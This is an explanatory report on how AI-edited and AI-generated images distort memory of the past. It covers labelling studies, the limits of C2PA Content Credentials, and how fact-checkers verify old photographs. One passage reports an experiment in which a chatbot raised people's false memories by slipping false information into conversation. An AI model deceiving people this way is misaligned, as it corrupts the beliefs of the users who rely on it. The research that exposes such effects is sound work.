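Captions can account for much of a doctored picture's effect. Nash describes an experiment by Frenda and colleagues in which nearly half of the participants said they remembered political events that had never happened. One doctored picture showed George W. Bush with a famous baseball player. The scene was damaging only because the caption placed it in the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina.

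### The experiment with AI edits

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested AI edits on 200 people in the United States. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, included Elizabeth Loftus, who also worked on the 2007 study. They registered their plan in advance and published the results in April 2025 at CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference.

The experiment took each participant through four steps:

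1. They looked through 24 unedited pictures for two minutes. These included everyday scenes, news photographs and archival material.
2. They played Pac-Man for two minutes.
3. They looked at a second set, which differed between four groups of about 50. All four groups saw a label calling the pictures AI-enhanced.
4. They answered a question about each original picture, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They could also say they were unsure.

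The researchers used Adobe Photoshop's AI tools to edit 12 of the 24 pictures. They added a military vehicle to one, removed signs of melting ice from another and changed a runner's ethnicity in a third. For two of the groups, they also turned the pictures into five-second videos with Luma's Dream Machine. They counted a wrong answer about an original as a false memory.

| Second set | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them (1 to 7) |
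|---|---|---|
| The same unedited pictures | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the unedited pictures | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Videos made from the AI-edited pictures | 4.6 | 5.4 |

People who saw the edited pictures had 1.67 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals twice, and people who saw videos of the edited pictures had 2.05 times as many. The videos led to about 2.4 extra mistakes in 12 questions. People who saw the videos were also 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as those who saw the originals. The smaller rise in confidence among people who saw the edited stills was not statistically significant.

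The groups did equally well on the 12 unedited pictures, so the edits seem to have misled them. The pattern also held for the edited documentary and archival pictures, although there were only four. Younger people were slightly more susceptible. Neither familiarity with AI filters nor scepticism towards the media and institutions made a clear difference.

The term "false memory" is too strong for some of these mistakes. A participant who remembered both versions of a wedding picture but forgot which came first would be confused about the source, though their memory of the original survived. Another who had barely noticed the bride the first time might have relied on the second picture because it was the only one they remembered. Both would be wrong about the original, which matters if the edited copy is the one kept on the phone.

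The experiment can't show how many mistakes the "enhanced" label prevented, because every group saw it. The label was also a poor warning that soldiers had been removed from the photograph, since most people would expect an enhanced photograph to be brighter or sharper.

The same team's *Slip Through the Chat* (2025) describes an experiment with 180 people in which a chatbot also increased false memories by slipping false information into a conversation. The result supports the broader idea that AI can distort memory, but it doesn't replicate the findings about pictures.

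### People who edit their own past

In the experiments above, somebody else altered the pictures. For *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) instead watched 12 people in Australia edit their own photographs and then interviewed them. Each person brought pictures from about one, five and ten years earlier and typed requests asking an AI editor to change them.

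The participants cared more about "felt memory", Wu and colleagues' term for how a moment had seemed to them, than about factual accuracy. One woman remembered a day as unbearably hot, but her photograph looked overcast, so she added sunshine. Another tidied a string of "Happy Birthday" balloons that had lost some letters before anyone took the photograph. She preferred the edited version because it looked like what she had seen when she first opened the door, and she didn't mind that the editor had misspelled "Birthday".

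It is hard to call her simply mistaken, because the photograph accurately showed one moment and she was remembering an earlier one. All 12 participants said that editing made them notice new details or recall things they had forgotten, and several described it as reliving the event. Eight suggested that such editing could help people with memory difficulties. These effects would benefit a family looking through an album together, but a test that counts only wrong answers would not measure them.

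Most participants did not want faces altered. They rated how real each edited picture looked, with 3 meaning as real as the original. Pictures with altered weather averaged 4.75, though there were only four, and pictures with altered faces averaged 2.80. Some Asian participants disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles that the editor gave them.

The participants also noticed losses. When one woman asked the editor to remove a crowd, it also removed a landmark on a pier, and she was briefly unsure where she had taken the picture. In another photograph, she had replaced a friend's hat with her own. The two had swapped hats that day, and she realised that in a few years the edited picture might make her forget the story. Eight of the 12 participants worried that convincing edits could change their memories.

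This was a small study of a single session, and Wu and colleagues did not check whether the recovered memories were accurate. They had no comparison group that only looked at old photographs for the same length of time, which might have brought back just as many memories. The benefits also depend on having been there. A grandchild who inherits the picture to which one woman added sunshine will not know, as she does, that the sky was edited, and will take it as evidence of the weather.

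### What labels do to the pictures around them

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran one of the fullest tests of AI labels on images. They showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether the claim in each post was true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made images, and half of the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

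The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | Fewer people believed it | Fewer people believed it |
| Image made by a person | No clear change | More people believed it |

Participants seem to have treated a label on an image as a sign that the claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true, instead of thinking harder about the claims. The intended benefit was small. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

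Both side effects matter for historical pictures. A genuine photograph with a false caption is one of the oldest ways to mislead people about the past, and it would carry no AI label. Readers may trust it more if other pictures on the page have labels. A label on an AI-coloured photograph of a real event, such as the wartime school prayer in Cambridgeshire, would be correct, but it might lead some readers to conclude that the children never prayed.

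*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings about disputed content make items without warnings more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. But Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they tested AI labels on news headlines, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, so the effect may depend on the medium. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative sample of British adults rated labelled text as less accurate, with limited wider effects.

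The wording of a label also affects how people respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues, who compared labels describing how a picture was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI did little to discourage people from engaging with those posts. In another study it cites, readers responded better to generated news images when a label explained that they were used to protect someone's privacy, though readers still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

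The labels in the experiments by Nash, Pataranutaporn and Höltervennhoff told people that someone had changed or generated a picture, but not which parts. A more specific caption, such as one saying that software invented the faces in the back row, might work better because viewers would know what to disregard, but these experiments didn't test one.

### Genuine photographs taken for fakes

People can also dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated. Staff at the Auschwitz Museum have seen comments under genuine pictures calling them AI, and *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) mentions a politician who publicly claimed that an authentic photograph of an opponent was AI-generated.

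*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports how well people told real images from AI-generated ones. They correctly identified about 80% of the real images and 58% of the AI images of everyday life, but only 40% of the AI images from more sensitive, high-stakes contexts.

When most pictures are genuine, people who mistake one in five genuine pictures for AI can reject far more real pictures than fakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and people judge them as they did the everyday images in this test. They would correctly identify about 29 of the fakes but also reject 190 of the 950 genuine pictures, so 87% of the pictures they called AI would be real. The share of fakes is an assumption, and people scrolling through a feed don't stop to judge every picture, so this example doesn't estimate how often such mistakes happen.

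The researchers asked participants which answer they leaned towards when they couldn't decide whether an image was real or AI-generated. Among those who had judged everyday images, 70% said AI, compared with 89% of those who had judged the sensitive ones. Yet the second group judged most of the AI images to be real. They may have felt sure about many pictures they got wrong, or they may be less suspicious in practice than they say they are.

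Suspicion helps only if people can tell real pictures from fake ones. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort real photographs from carefully chosen AI images, and they were right 54% of the time. Because this is close to guessing, people who become more suspicious will reject almost as many additional real pictures as fake ones.

Labels don't seem to settle these doubts. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' test, 67% of people who saw only correct labels said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there weren't any. The question may have prompted some of them to say so. Every group, with or without labels, also leaned towards disbelief, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an analysis of 67 papers that found the same tendency in judgements of news.

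These tests used general images, and the results could be better or worse for historical photographs. Viewers may recognise a famous picture or trust the grain of old film. But they may be suspicious of stiff poses, heavy retouching and overexposed faces, because most people no longer know why old photographs can look odd.

### From questionnaires to collective memory

Collective memory is the version of the past that a group shares and passes on through schools, museums, families and the media. None of these experiments measured it, and for several reasons their results may not apply to it.

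In the experiments that tested memory of public events and of AI-edited pictures, participants answered questions within minutes. Pataranutaporn and colleagues did not examine how long the false memories lasted or whether a correction would remove them. Nash suggests that a fake's influence could grow as people forget their doubts about it and keep only a vague sense of familiarity. It could also fade, as most memories of a picture seen once in a laboratory presumably do.

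The participants were also answering questions about events in their own lifetimes or pictures they had just seen. Hardly anyone who comes across a picture from 1863 or 1944 remembers the event it shows. They are learning about the event from the picture, which may make them easier to mislead. By contrast, many people have seen the photograph of the man in front of the tanks dozens of times and can compare a doctored version with what they remember.

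People outside a laboratory also see many pictures of the same subject, and they talk about them. A teacher or a relative may correct a false impression, or pass it on to people who never saw the picture. Experiments with one altered photograph can't detect a gradual change caused by hundreds of pictures with the same slant, such as those in the Facebook posts about concentration camps, with their grateful prisoners and shared bread. To find out whether such pictures change what people believe about the camps, researchers would have to follow viewers for months or years, record what they saw, and compare their beliefs with those of similar people who had seen genuine photographs.

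## What can Content Credentials prove about an old image?

Content Credentials can give people a file's history, which the labels in those experiments did not. The credentials are signed data, usually stored inside the image file, that describe where the file came from and how people changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led body with over 300 members, writes the standard. For an old photograph, Content Credentials can show that the file came from a particular library and that someone later repaired it with AI, but not that the photograph was genuine when it was scanned.

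### How a file gets its credentials

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls each signed bundle of data a *manifest*. When a library scans a photograph, its software could create one like this:

1. It writes statements about the file, for example that a scanner created it from a film negative on a certain date.
2. It runs the file through a formula that produces a *hash*, a long number that depends on every byte the formula covers.
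3. It lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
4. It packs everything into a manifest and embeds this in the file or stores it separately.

SHA-256, the formula in C2PA's examples, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, so two different files practically never get the same hash. Poynter points out that changing even one pixel breaks the match. C2PA calls the hash a *hard binding* because it ties the manifest to one exact file.

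Anyone who receives the file can open it in a checking program, which recalculates the hash and compares it with the recorded one. If a pixel has changed, the hashes will not match. The program then tests the signature against the signer's certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. Secure websites use the same type of certificate. This test fails if a signed statement has changed. Finally, the program looks for the authority on C2PA's trust list, a check that an impostor's home-made certificate would fail.

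According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a valid signature shows which key signed the data and that nobody has changed the data since. The checks do not test whether the signed statements are true, so if a cataloguer types 1953 instead of 1935, the software will sign the wrong date and every check will succeed.

When someone edits the file, the editing program creates a new manifest that lists the earlier version as its *parent*, and keeps the old manifest. Only the newest hash can match the edited picture, but a checking program can still verify the signature on the older manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, notes that a manifest can have at most one parent. A program that merged three signed scans into something like the Grant montage would list them as components instead.

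### A torn negative with two manifests

Suppose a library scans a 1935 film negative with a missing corner and publishes the scan as a signed file of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels. A user downloads the file and fills in the corner with a generative editor. The table shows the main entries under version 2.4 of the standard, following the examples in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026). The source types come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) list *Digital Source Type*.

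| | Library's manifest | User's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| First action | `c2pa.created` | `c2pa.opened` |
| Source type of the scan | `negativeFilm` | Listed in the parent's manifest |
| Parent | None | The library's file (`parentOf`) |
| Second action | None | `c2pa.edited` |
| Source type of the edit | None | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` |
| Changed region | None | 600 × 450 pixels in the lower right corner |
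| Likely signer | The library | The company that makes the editor |

The long source type means someone used generative AI to augment, correct or enhance the picture, and IPTC gives inpainting as an example. A viewer with a suitable checking program could see the library's name, both steps and a box around the corner, which makes up 2.25% of the picture. The manifest can also include the user's prompt and the model's name. In practice, another manifest would often come between these two, because libraries tend to publish a smaller copy and keep the master.

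The box is accurate only if the editor changed nothing outside it. C2PA lets a program that doesn't work within clear boundaries leave out the region. If a program redrew the whole image but listed only the corner, every check would still succeed. A sceptical viewer could download the library's file, use the hash in the first manifest to confirm that it is the right one, and subtract it from the edited version to see what changed.

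The source type also depends on a developer's judgement. IPTC has a milder type, `algorithmicallyEnhanced`, for sharpening and noise reduction that don't change the main content. A developer could choose it even for a face with invented eyelashes, and viewers would not learn that AI had added them.

### After a screenshot

If the user posts the repaired picture and someone takes a screenshot, the screenshot is a new file without either manifest. A viewer who checks it will find no record of the library, the negative, the edit or the box, only a photograph that seems undamaged. A checking program would return the same blank result for a completely invented image. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes the origin of an image with missing credentials as "unresolved".

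A screenshot program that supports the standard could add its own manifest with the source type `screenCapture`. The source type would be correct, but the viewer would learn only that someone had captured a screen.

C2PA's remedy for a lost manifest is a *soft binding*, which helps a checking program find a copy online. A soft binding can be an invisible watermark, which is an identifier hidden in the pixels, or a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from how the picture looks.

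| | Hash | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the picture | No | Slightly | No |
| Can survive a screenshot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning of a match | This is the exact file | The picture contains this identifier | The picture looks nearly the same |

Both kinds work only if somebody has already put the manifest in an online repository and the checking program knows which repository to search. The standard does not prescribe a central repository, as C2PA (2025) explains in a paper answering common questions about it.

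Fingerprints are particularly weak at distinguishing a restored photograph from the original. The torn scan and the repaired version differ in little more than one corner, so a search for the user's picture could easily return the library's manifest. C2PA recommends that a person review any match. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) rule out fingerprints for high-confidence results but consider them useful to investigators who compare pictures by hand. Historians usually work this way, and even the wrong manifest would lead them to the library's scan, where they could see that the corner is missing.

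A watermark can cause the same mix-up if the library put it in the scan and the editor left it there. Because watermarks alter pixels, libraries would also have good reason to add them only to copies and keep them out of their masters. Watermarks may not work at all for some documents. Young and colleagues note that robust techniques are lacking for binary images, in which every pixel is pure black or pure white. Many scans of printed pages and microfilm are binary.

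The best-known watermark, Google's SynthID, instead serves mainly to mark a picture as the product of an AI tool. OpenAI's checker exposed the false photograph of a woman carrying a British merchant by detecting this mark. Apple has adopted SynthID for iOS 27, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). If an AI editing tool adds such a mark to every picture it returns, a real photograph with one repaired corner will carry the same mark as a scene that never happened.

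Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic pictures appear synthetic or synthetic pictures appear authentic. A Holocaust denier, for example, could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine camp photograph and circulate the copy, with its correct AI mark, as proof that the original was fake. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where an image was edited and, when possible, a thumbnail of the source image. They get the most reliable results by combining watermarks with securely signed manifests, so that the watermark leads back to a manifest containing the details.

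### Ninety-one years without a signature

New photographs can be signed almost as soon as they are taken, which leaves little opportunity to tamper with them first. The iPhone 18 Pro's Reference Image feature signs the pixel data immediately after capture, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026). It also preserves an original that nobody can alter, according to Pogorelec's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026).

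If a library scans a 1935 negative and signs the scan in 2026, the signature is 91 years newer than the negative. The standard allows a signer to add credentials retroactively and include whatever the signer asserts about the item's history. The library can include the date 1935, but the evidence for it has to come from the negative, the catalogue and ownership records. The signature only shows that the library vouches for the date.

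A fake photograph can have valid and accurate Content Credentials. Suppose a forger uses AI to generate a picture of a street that never existed, prints it on old photographic paper and sells it to a museum as a view from 1910. The museum scans it in good faith and signs the file with the source type `print`, which IPTC defines as digitised from a non-transparent medium such as a photographic print. Both the source type and the museum's name are correct. The hash matches, the signature is valid and the certificate authority is on the trust list.

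The Grant montage could also receive valid credentials under its old title. A viewer might then take the signature as confirmation that Grant was at City Point, unless the Library of Congress copied its catalogue note about the montage into the manifest.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can verify that a camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. This helps detect fakes photographed from a monitor, but a genuine print from 1910 is also flat, so a curator's photograph of one would presumably fail the same test.

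Part of the confusion comes from the word "authenticity". In the C2PA specification, it means a set of facts that software can cryptographically verify as free from tampering. The signed scan of the forged street scene meets that definition but not the archivist's, because the picture isn't what the museum says it is. The Digital Object Authenticity Working Group, a heritage group preparing a white paper on digitisation (DOAWG, 2026), uses a broader idea that combines provenance with visual accuracy and context. A signed scan could still lack visual accuracy if, for instance, its tones were wrong, or lack context if its caption was missing.

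Credentials are much better at showing that a copy matches what an archive holds. In *C2PA for G+LAM*, a Library of Congress presentation, Murray and Potter (2025) ask whether credentials could reduce the paperwork for certified copies, and what role they could play when someone uses a historical map to prove a land claim. A court could confirm that a file was exactly the one an archive had signed, without sending anyone to the archive. Historians and lawyers would still have to determine whether the surveyor drew the boundary in the right place.

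A signature can also include a time-stamp from a separate service, called a time-stamp authority, confirming that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. If a different version of the 1935 picture appears in 2030, a time-stamp from 2026 would show that the library's version already existed. That would rule out a claim that the library made its scan in response to the dispute, but it wouldn't settle which version is right.

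### What Northwestern found when it tried

Northwestern University Libraries spent part of 2025 working out how to add Content Credentials to its digital collections. *2025 Content Credentials Progress Report* (Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner, 2025) describes meetings with staff, mock-ups of what users would see and a plan for the metadata. Tests of signing were still to come when the report was written that December.

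They wanted someone who finds a stray image online to be able to tell where it came from, and chose eight fields:

- the host institution
- the terms of use
- the title
- the date of the original
- the format of the original, such as "black-and-white negatives"
- the creator
- the item's location, given as a catalogue number or a collection name
- a permanent identifier that leads to the item's page in the library's digital collections

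The permanent identifier may be the most useful of these for old material. The library can correct a date or add a doubt to the full record after copies have circulated, and anyone who follows the link will see the change. None of the eight fields describes who owned the item before the library did.

Signing turned out to be an administrative problem. The university had a free supply of S/MIME certificates, which people mainly use to sign email. One staff member had permission to generate them, but nobody on campus had ever done so. Document-signing certificates would cost more. Zellner and colleagues planned to try the free ones first because C2PA lists them as acceptable.

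That choice may defeat much of the purpose of signing the files. Since version 2.2, from May 2025, C2PA has restricted its trust list to certificates issued specifically for signing Content Credentials. A checking program might therefore confirm that a Northwestern file was unchanged but fail to recognise Northwestern as a trusted signer.

Delivering the files is harder still. Like many libraries, Northwestern uses an image server that follows IIIF, the International Image Interoperability Framework. When a reader zooms in on a photograph, the server makes a new copy of the requested area at the requested size. Zellner and colleagues say this complicates keeping provenance information with the files. They also say their repository tools do not record what staff do to a file after it enters the system. A library that logs such changes in PREMIS would at least have a record of them.

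They are considering linking each image to credentials in the library's own repository, which staff could update. They call this a soft binding, although C2PA reserves the term for watermarks and fingerprints. The difference matters because, under C2PA's rules, a manifest stored outside the file still has to match the file's hash, so it would fail on every resized copy. The server would have to sign each copy when creating it, or the library would also need a watermark or fingerprint.

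### Adobe's influence and the case for joining anyway

Zellner and colleagues report that libraries and museums have been cautious about C2PA because of its close association with Adobe, the maker of Photoshop. The tools are open source now, but some people worry that Adobe will eventually steer users towards paid products. Heritage institutions are also less involved in the project than the advertising, news and commerce industries, so the results suit those industries better.

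Northwestern decided to go ahead because the infrastructure already exists and enough organisations support it. This is a good practical argument, but it does not answer the complaint about who shapes the standard. If a library invented its own signatures, no browser or editor could read them. Storing credentials in the library's own repository, as Northwestern plans, would reduce dependence on any one company, but the library would still need a certificate from an authority on C2PA's list.

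Others are trying to influence C2PA from within. The Library of Congress started a group in January 2025 for governments, libraries, archives and museums. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity*, by Potter, Brador and Murray, lists questions the group's members want to answer. One is how C2PA could "enable provenance chains" for files without credentials, which make up nearly all of these institutions' holdings. Another is how to connect derivatives with their originals. The chair of C2PA's technical working group told the Library's team that now was the time for feedback from preservation specialists.

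A reader commented on the announcement, saying that the group should not promise more than C2PA can deliver and that simpler, more robust options existed. The Library's staff answered that C2PA was only one possibility and that they also planned to document how existing preservation systems store the same information.

### Stolen keys and expired certificates

The reader recommended the blog of Hacker Factor. Neal Krawetz of that company later co-wrote one of the most critical assessments of the C2PA standard, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or other high-stakes uses.

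Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking program still accepted the signature. Another program rejected it, but neither reported the revocation. The Content Credentials standard makes revocation checks optional, partly to protect privacy.

A thief who stole a library's private key could exploit the same gap. Even after the library reported the theft, some programs might keep accepting fakes signed with the key. C2PA recommends that signers store evidence of a certificate's status in the manifest, but a thief could leave it out.

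Certificates also expire, which is a serious problem for institutions that keep things for centuries. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA's answer is to add a trusted time-stamp before the certificate expires, and more later if needed. This can work, but a library must track the expiry dates for its entire collection, much as it already tracks ageing file formats.

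Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker can replace a time-stamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest time-stamp authority would presumably give the replacement a later date, so the attack seems more likely to make an old scan look recent than to make a recent one look old. That could still be a problem for a library that wanted to show it had its version first.

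Another weakness is that the standard lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, so some information outside the manifest can be changed without breaking the credentials. The team did this with the location data in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. It is therefore safer for libraries to put the date and the photographer's name inside the manifest, where the signature covers them, than to rely on the older metadata fields that many photo programs let anyone edit.

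The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, have since incorporated some of the team's suggestions, and C2PA now defines security levels for signing certificates. But version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the team's concerns. These flaws matter most when someone has a strong reason to forge a signature, as in the land claim, and much less for the images of invented Holocaust victims on Facebook, whose makers reached their audience without any credentials.

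### Names in the file

A detailed history can identify someone who wants to stay anonymous. In *c2pa*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software, and later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. If the software puts her details in the credentials, the file could identify her even though she never used AI.

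A family historian who restores a portrait may type the names of living relatives into the prompt, or explain which cousin was adopted. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information and says developers should obtain consent before embedding them. For a repaired tear, the credentials probably need to record only the edited region and the model, so the private part of the prompt can be left out.

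### Who writes and keeps credentials in late 2026

Several of the most prominent adopters of Content Credentials make cameras and phones. Sony's service covers still pictures but not video as of December 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro signs its photographs. Signing by cameras and phones does little for material from before digital photography, except when someone copies a print with a phone. For an old photograph, the scanner, the library's software, the editing software and the website where people see it all need to support Content Credentials.

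There is little evidence that scanners support C2PA. Potter and colleagues list scanners among the products that have adopted it but do not name a model. A library can instead sign files after scanning, though someone could change them in the short period before they are signed.

Software for managing collections has begun to support Content Credentials. In September 2026 the Norwegian company Fotoware announced a digital asset management (DAM) feature that handles credentials from capture to publication, according to blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026). Many museums keep their pictures in DAM systems, and those that already use Fotoware's may avoid some of the work that Northwestern had to plan for itself.

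Among image editors, Adobe's have the best-documented support for Content Credentials. According to the company's instructions, cited by Murray and Potter, users can attach credentials to a file, publish them to Adobe's online credentials store, or do both. The online copy is valuable because, as C2PA acknowledges, social media platforms often remove or corrupt credentials when they resize or recompress a picture.

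Potter and colleagues mention LinkedIn and Meta's products among the places where interest in C2PA has grown. But a platform can read an image's credentials, show a short label and discard the rest. Young and colleagues urge platforms to keep the details of where edits occurred and let users download the complete manifest. Without those details, viewers see only a general AI label instead of a box around the repaired corner.

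The British government is also trying out credentials on its own communications, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, an October 2026 announcement. Legal duties to mark AI content may push more companies to support the standard. Neither development will put credentials on the many old photographs that libraries scanned and published years ago, copies of which have spread across the internet. A library can sign its own files now, but only a watermark or fingerprint could connect the existing copies to those files, and copies without a watermark could be connected only by fingerprint.

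## How can someone tell whether a historical image has been altered?

Most old pictures online have no signed history, so anyone who wants to check one has to compare it with other evidence. Fact-checkers and archivists work in roughly this order:

1. Trace the earliest copy.
2. Find the catalogue entry of the institution that holds the original, or the publication that first printed it.
3. Compare the two pictures region by region.
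4. Check lettering, dress, objects and dates against the period.
5. Only then use detection software.

In January 2024 a "vintage" advertisement for a constipation remedy called "poop juice" spread on social media, and sellers put it on products on eBay and Etsy. Snopes began with a reverse image search, which finds web pages with similar pictures. Using the search service TinEye, it found a nearly identical advertisement, online since at least 2009, in which the nurse was holding two cups of Coca-Cola. Posts from that time dated the advertisement to 1952, and Snopes then found it in the 3 March 1952 issue of LIFE magazine. Comparing the magazine page with the "poop juice" version was enough to show that the latter had been altered. An image-analysis tool, FotoForensics, also indicated digital editing.

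The posts from 2009 were only a lead, since they could have shown another altered version. The magazine was much better evidence because it dated from when the advertisement appeared.

### Why the original settles more than a visual flaw

By comparing a picture with the original, a checker can see exactly what changed, however good the image model was. The comparison can also show that a strange detail was not added by editing, if the archive's copy has it too. A visible flaw, such as a hand with six fingers, shows that something is wrong with a picture, but not what the hand looked like before or whether the rest of the scene is real, and a picture without flaws may still be false.

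The date of a copy can rule out today's AI tools even when its source is unclear. The genuine photograph of a woman carrying a merchant has been on Wikimedia Commons since 2013, long before anyone could generate a convincing photograph from a typed description, although someone could still have doctored it by hand.

Looking for the largest and least cropped copy also helps. When Thompson investigated the fake version of that photograph, the copy on X was a narrow vertical crop. An Instagram post from eight days earlier had a wider version with two more figures in the background, and a sharper copy on Facebook made the malformed hands easier to see.

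A catalogue entry usually gives a date and a maker, and sometimes a warning like the one on the Grant montage. A checker can bring the archive's picture and the suspect one to the same size, then compare the faces, hands, lettering and background in turn. Differences in tone and cropping are weak evidence of alteration, because two scans of one print often differ in these ways. A change in the shape of an object, such as a cup, is much stronger evidence. Photographers also took several pictures of the same scene, so if everyone's pose differs slightly, the archive's picture may be a different shot instead of the original.

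### Checking a picture against its period

In *Does This Image Show An Old Winston Cigarette Ad Targeting Pregnant Women?*, Hudnall checked an advertisement in which a pregnant smoker looks forward to "a slim baby". Timothy Dewhirst, a professor who studies tobacco industry documents, pointed out that its health warning came from a 1984 US law, while its design seemed to date from the 1950s. The two would not appear together on a real advertisement. A reverse image search traced the image to a 2012 contest for parodies of bad advertisements, which it had won.

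For film, DW's *Spotting AI-generated 'historical' images* (2026) suggests first asking whether anyone could have recorded the scene. This rules out a video of ancient Pompeii, but not supposed security-camera footage of the Chernobyl explosion, because such cameras existed in 1986. For cases like that, DW recommends asking who posted the video and why, and comparing it with material from archives and museums.

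Fact-checkers can also miss an original, as DW did with the colour film of the Iwo Jima flag-raising, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none ever existed.

### When no original turns up

A picture with no trace before recent posts is suspect, especially if it is memorable enough that earlier copies would be expected. Thompson expected a photograph as memorable as the one labelled 1903 to have left some trace online or in print, but it had left none. An unknown couple's wedding portrait may have no earlier trace simply because a grandchild scanned it last week. Search engines also miss unscanned prints, most microfilm and anything behind a login.

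Family photographs are often on sites that require a login. Tree With No Name's *AI Never Met Your Ancestor* (2025) describes how to look for the unenhanced version of a portrait on Ancestry. The blogger first opens the gallery of the person who shared the coloured picture, where the original may be next to it. If it isn't, the blogger searches for the ancestor by name and limits the results to photographs and scanned documents that members have made public. This can still fail if the owner has deleted the family tree, made it private, or thrown away the original after colouring it.

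The remaining option is to ask whoever posted the picture, who may still have the print. A scan of the back might show a photographer's stamp or a handwritten name. An archive can also check boxes it has never digitised.

If no original survives, a checker can still compare the picture with other evidence about the same person or place, as Ebbrecht-Hartmann did with the surviving photographs of Ravensbrück. A contradiction can show that the picture or its caption is false, but agreement rarely proves that either is true, since a forger could have used the same sources. A picture that merely agrees with the other evidence should therefore be described as "unverified". A family can keep an enhanced portrait as its only likeness of someone, but shouldn't use it to judge which relatives inherited that person's features.

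A watermark check is useful mainly when it finds a watermark. OpenAI's checker detected one in only 36 of 200 pictures from the company's GPT-Image-2 model, according to *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), partly because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark when the pictures were made. The checker found no watermarks in 200 real pictures.

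### What detectors catch

Detection software looks for statistical traces that image models leave in the pixels. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. The ten detectors that were conventional image classifiers caught, on average, 28% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine ones.

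Eight general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, did better, catching 52% and wrongly flagging 6%. They could use information about events as well as visual traces. One of them, Kimi K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived. Similar information might expose a helmet that is too modern for the date in a photograph's caption. However, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been exposed to some of these pictures before, so they could do worse on a new fake. Fifteen of the 24 detectors accepted as real an invented historical photograph of a baby seat attached to the outside of a car.

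Edits to real photographs were especially difficult to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edited pictures. In 17 of these pairs, most detectors classified both versions as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a street to make it look as if a fire hazard was gone, and no detector classified both pictures correctly. The detectors processed only one picture at a time, but a person with both could spot the missing vehicles in seconds.

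In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025), Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues found that three detectors did little better than guessing when an edit covered less than 5% of the picture, and much better when it covered more than 20%. The repaired corner of the 1935 negative covers 2.25% of the picture, so it would fall into the first group. The detectors also failed on edits made with Adobe Firefly and the Flux models, but those edits covered only 5.5% of the picture on average, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of size.

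The closest thing to a test on archival scans used modern pictures. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* tested detectors on real and AI-generated images that had been printed and then scanned or photographed, or photographed from a screen or projection. Sixteen of 17 detectors caught fewer of the AI images after this copying, and the best one overall dropped from 94% to 64%. Another fell from 91% to almost zero because it labeled nearly everything real. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also wrongly flagged 23% of the copies of genuine photographs, compared with 7% of the original files.

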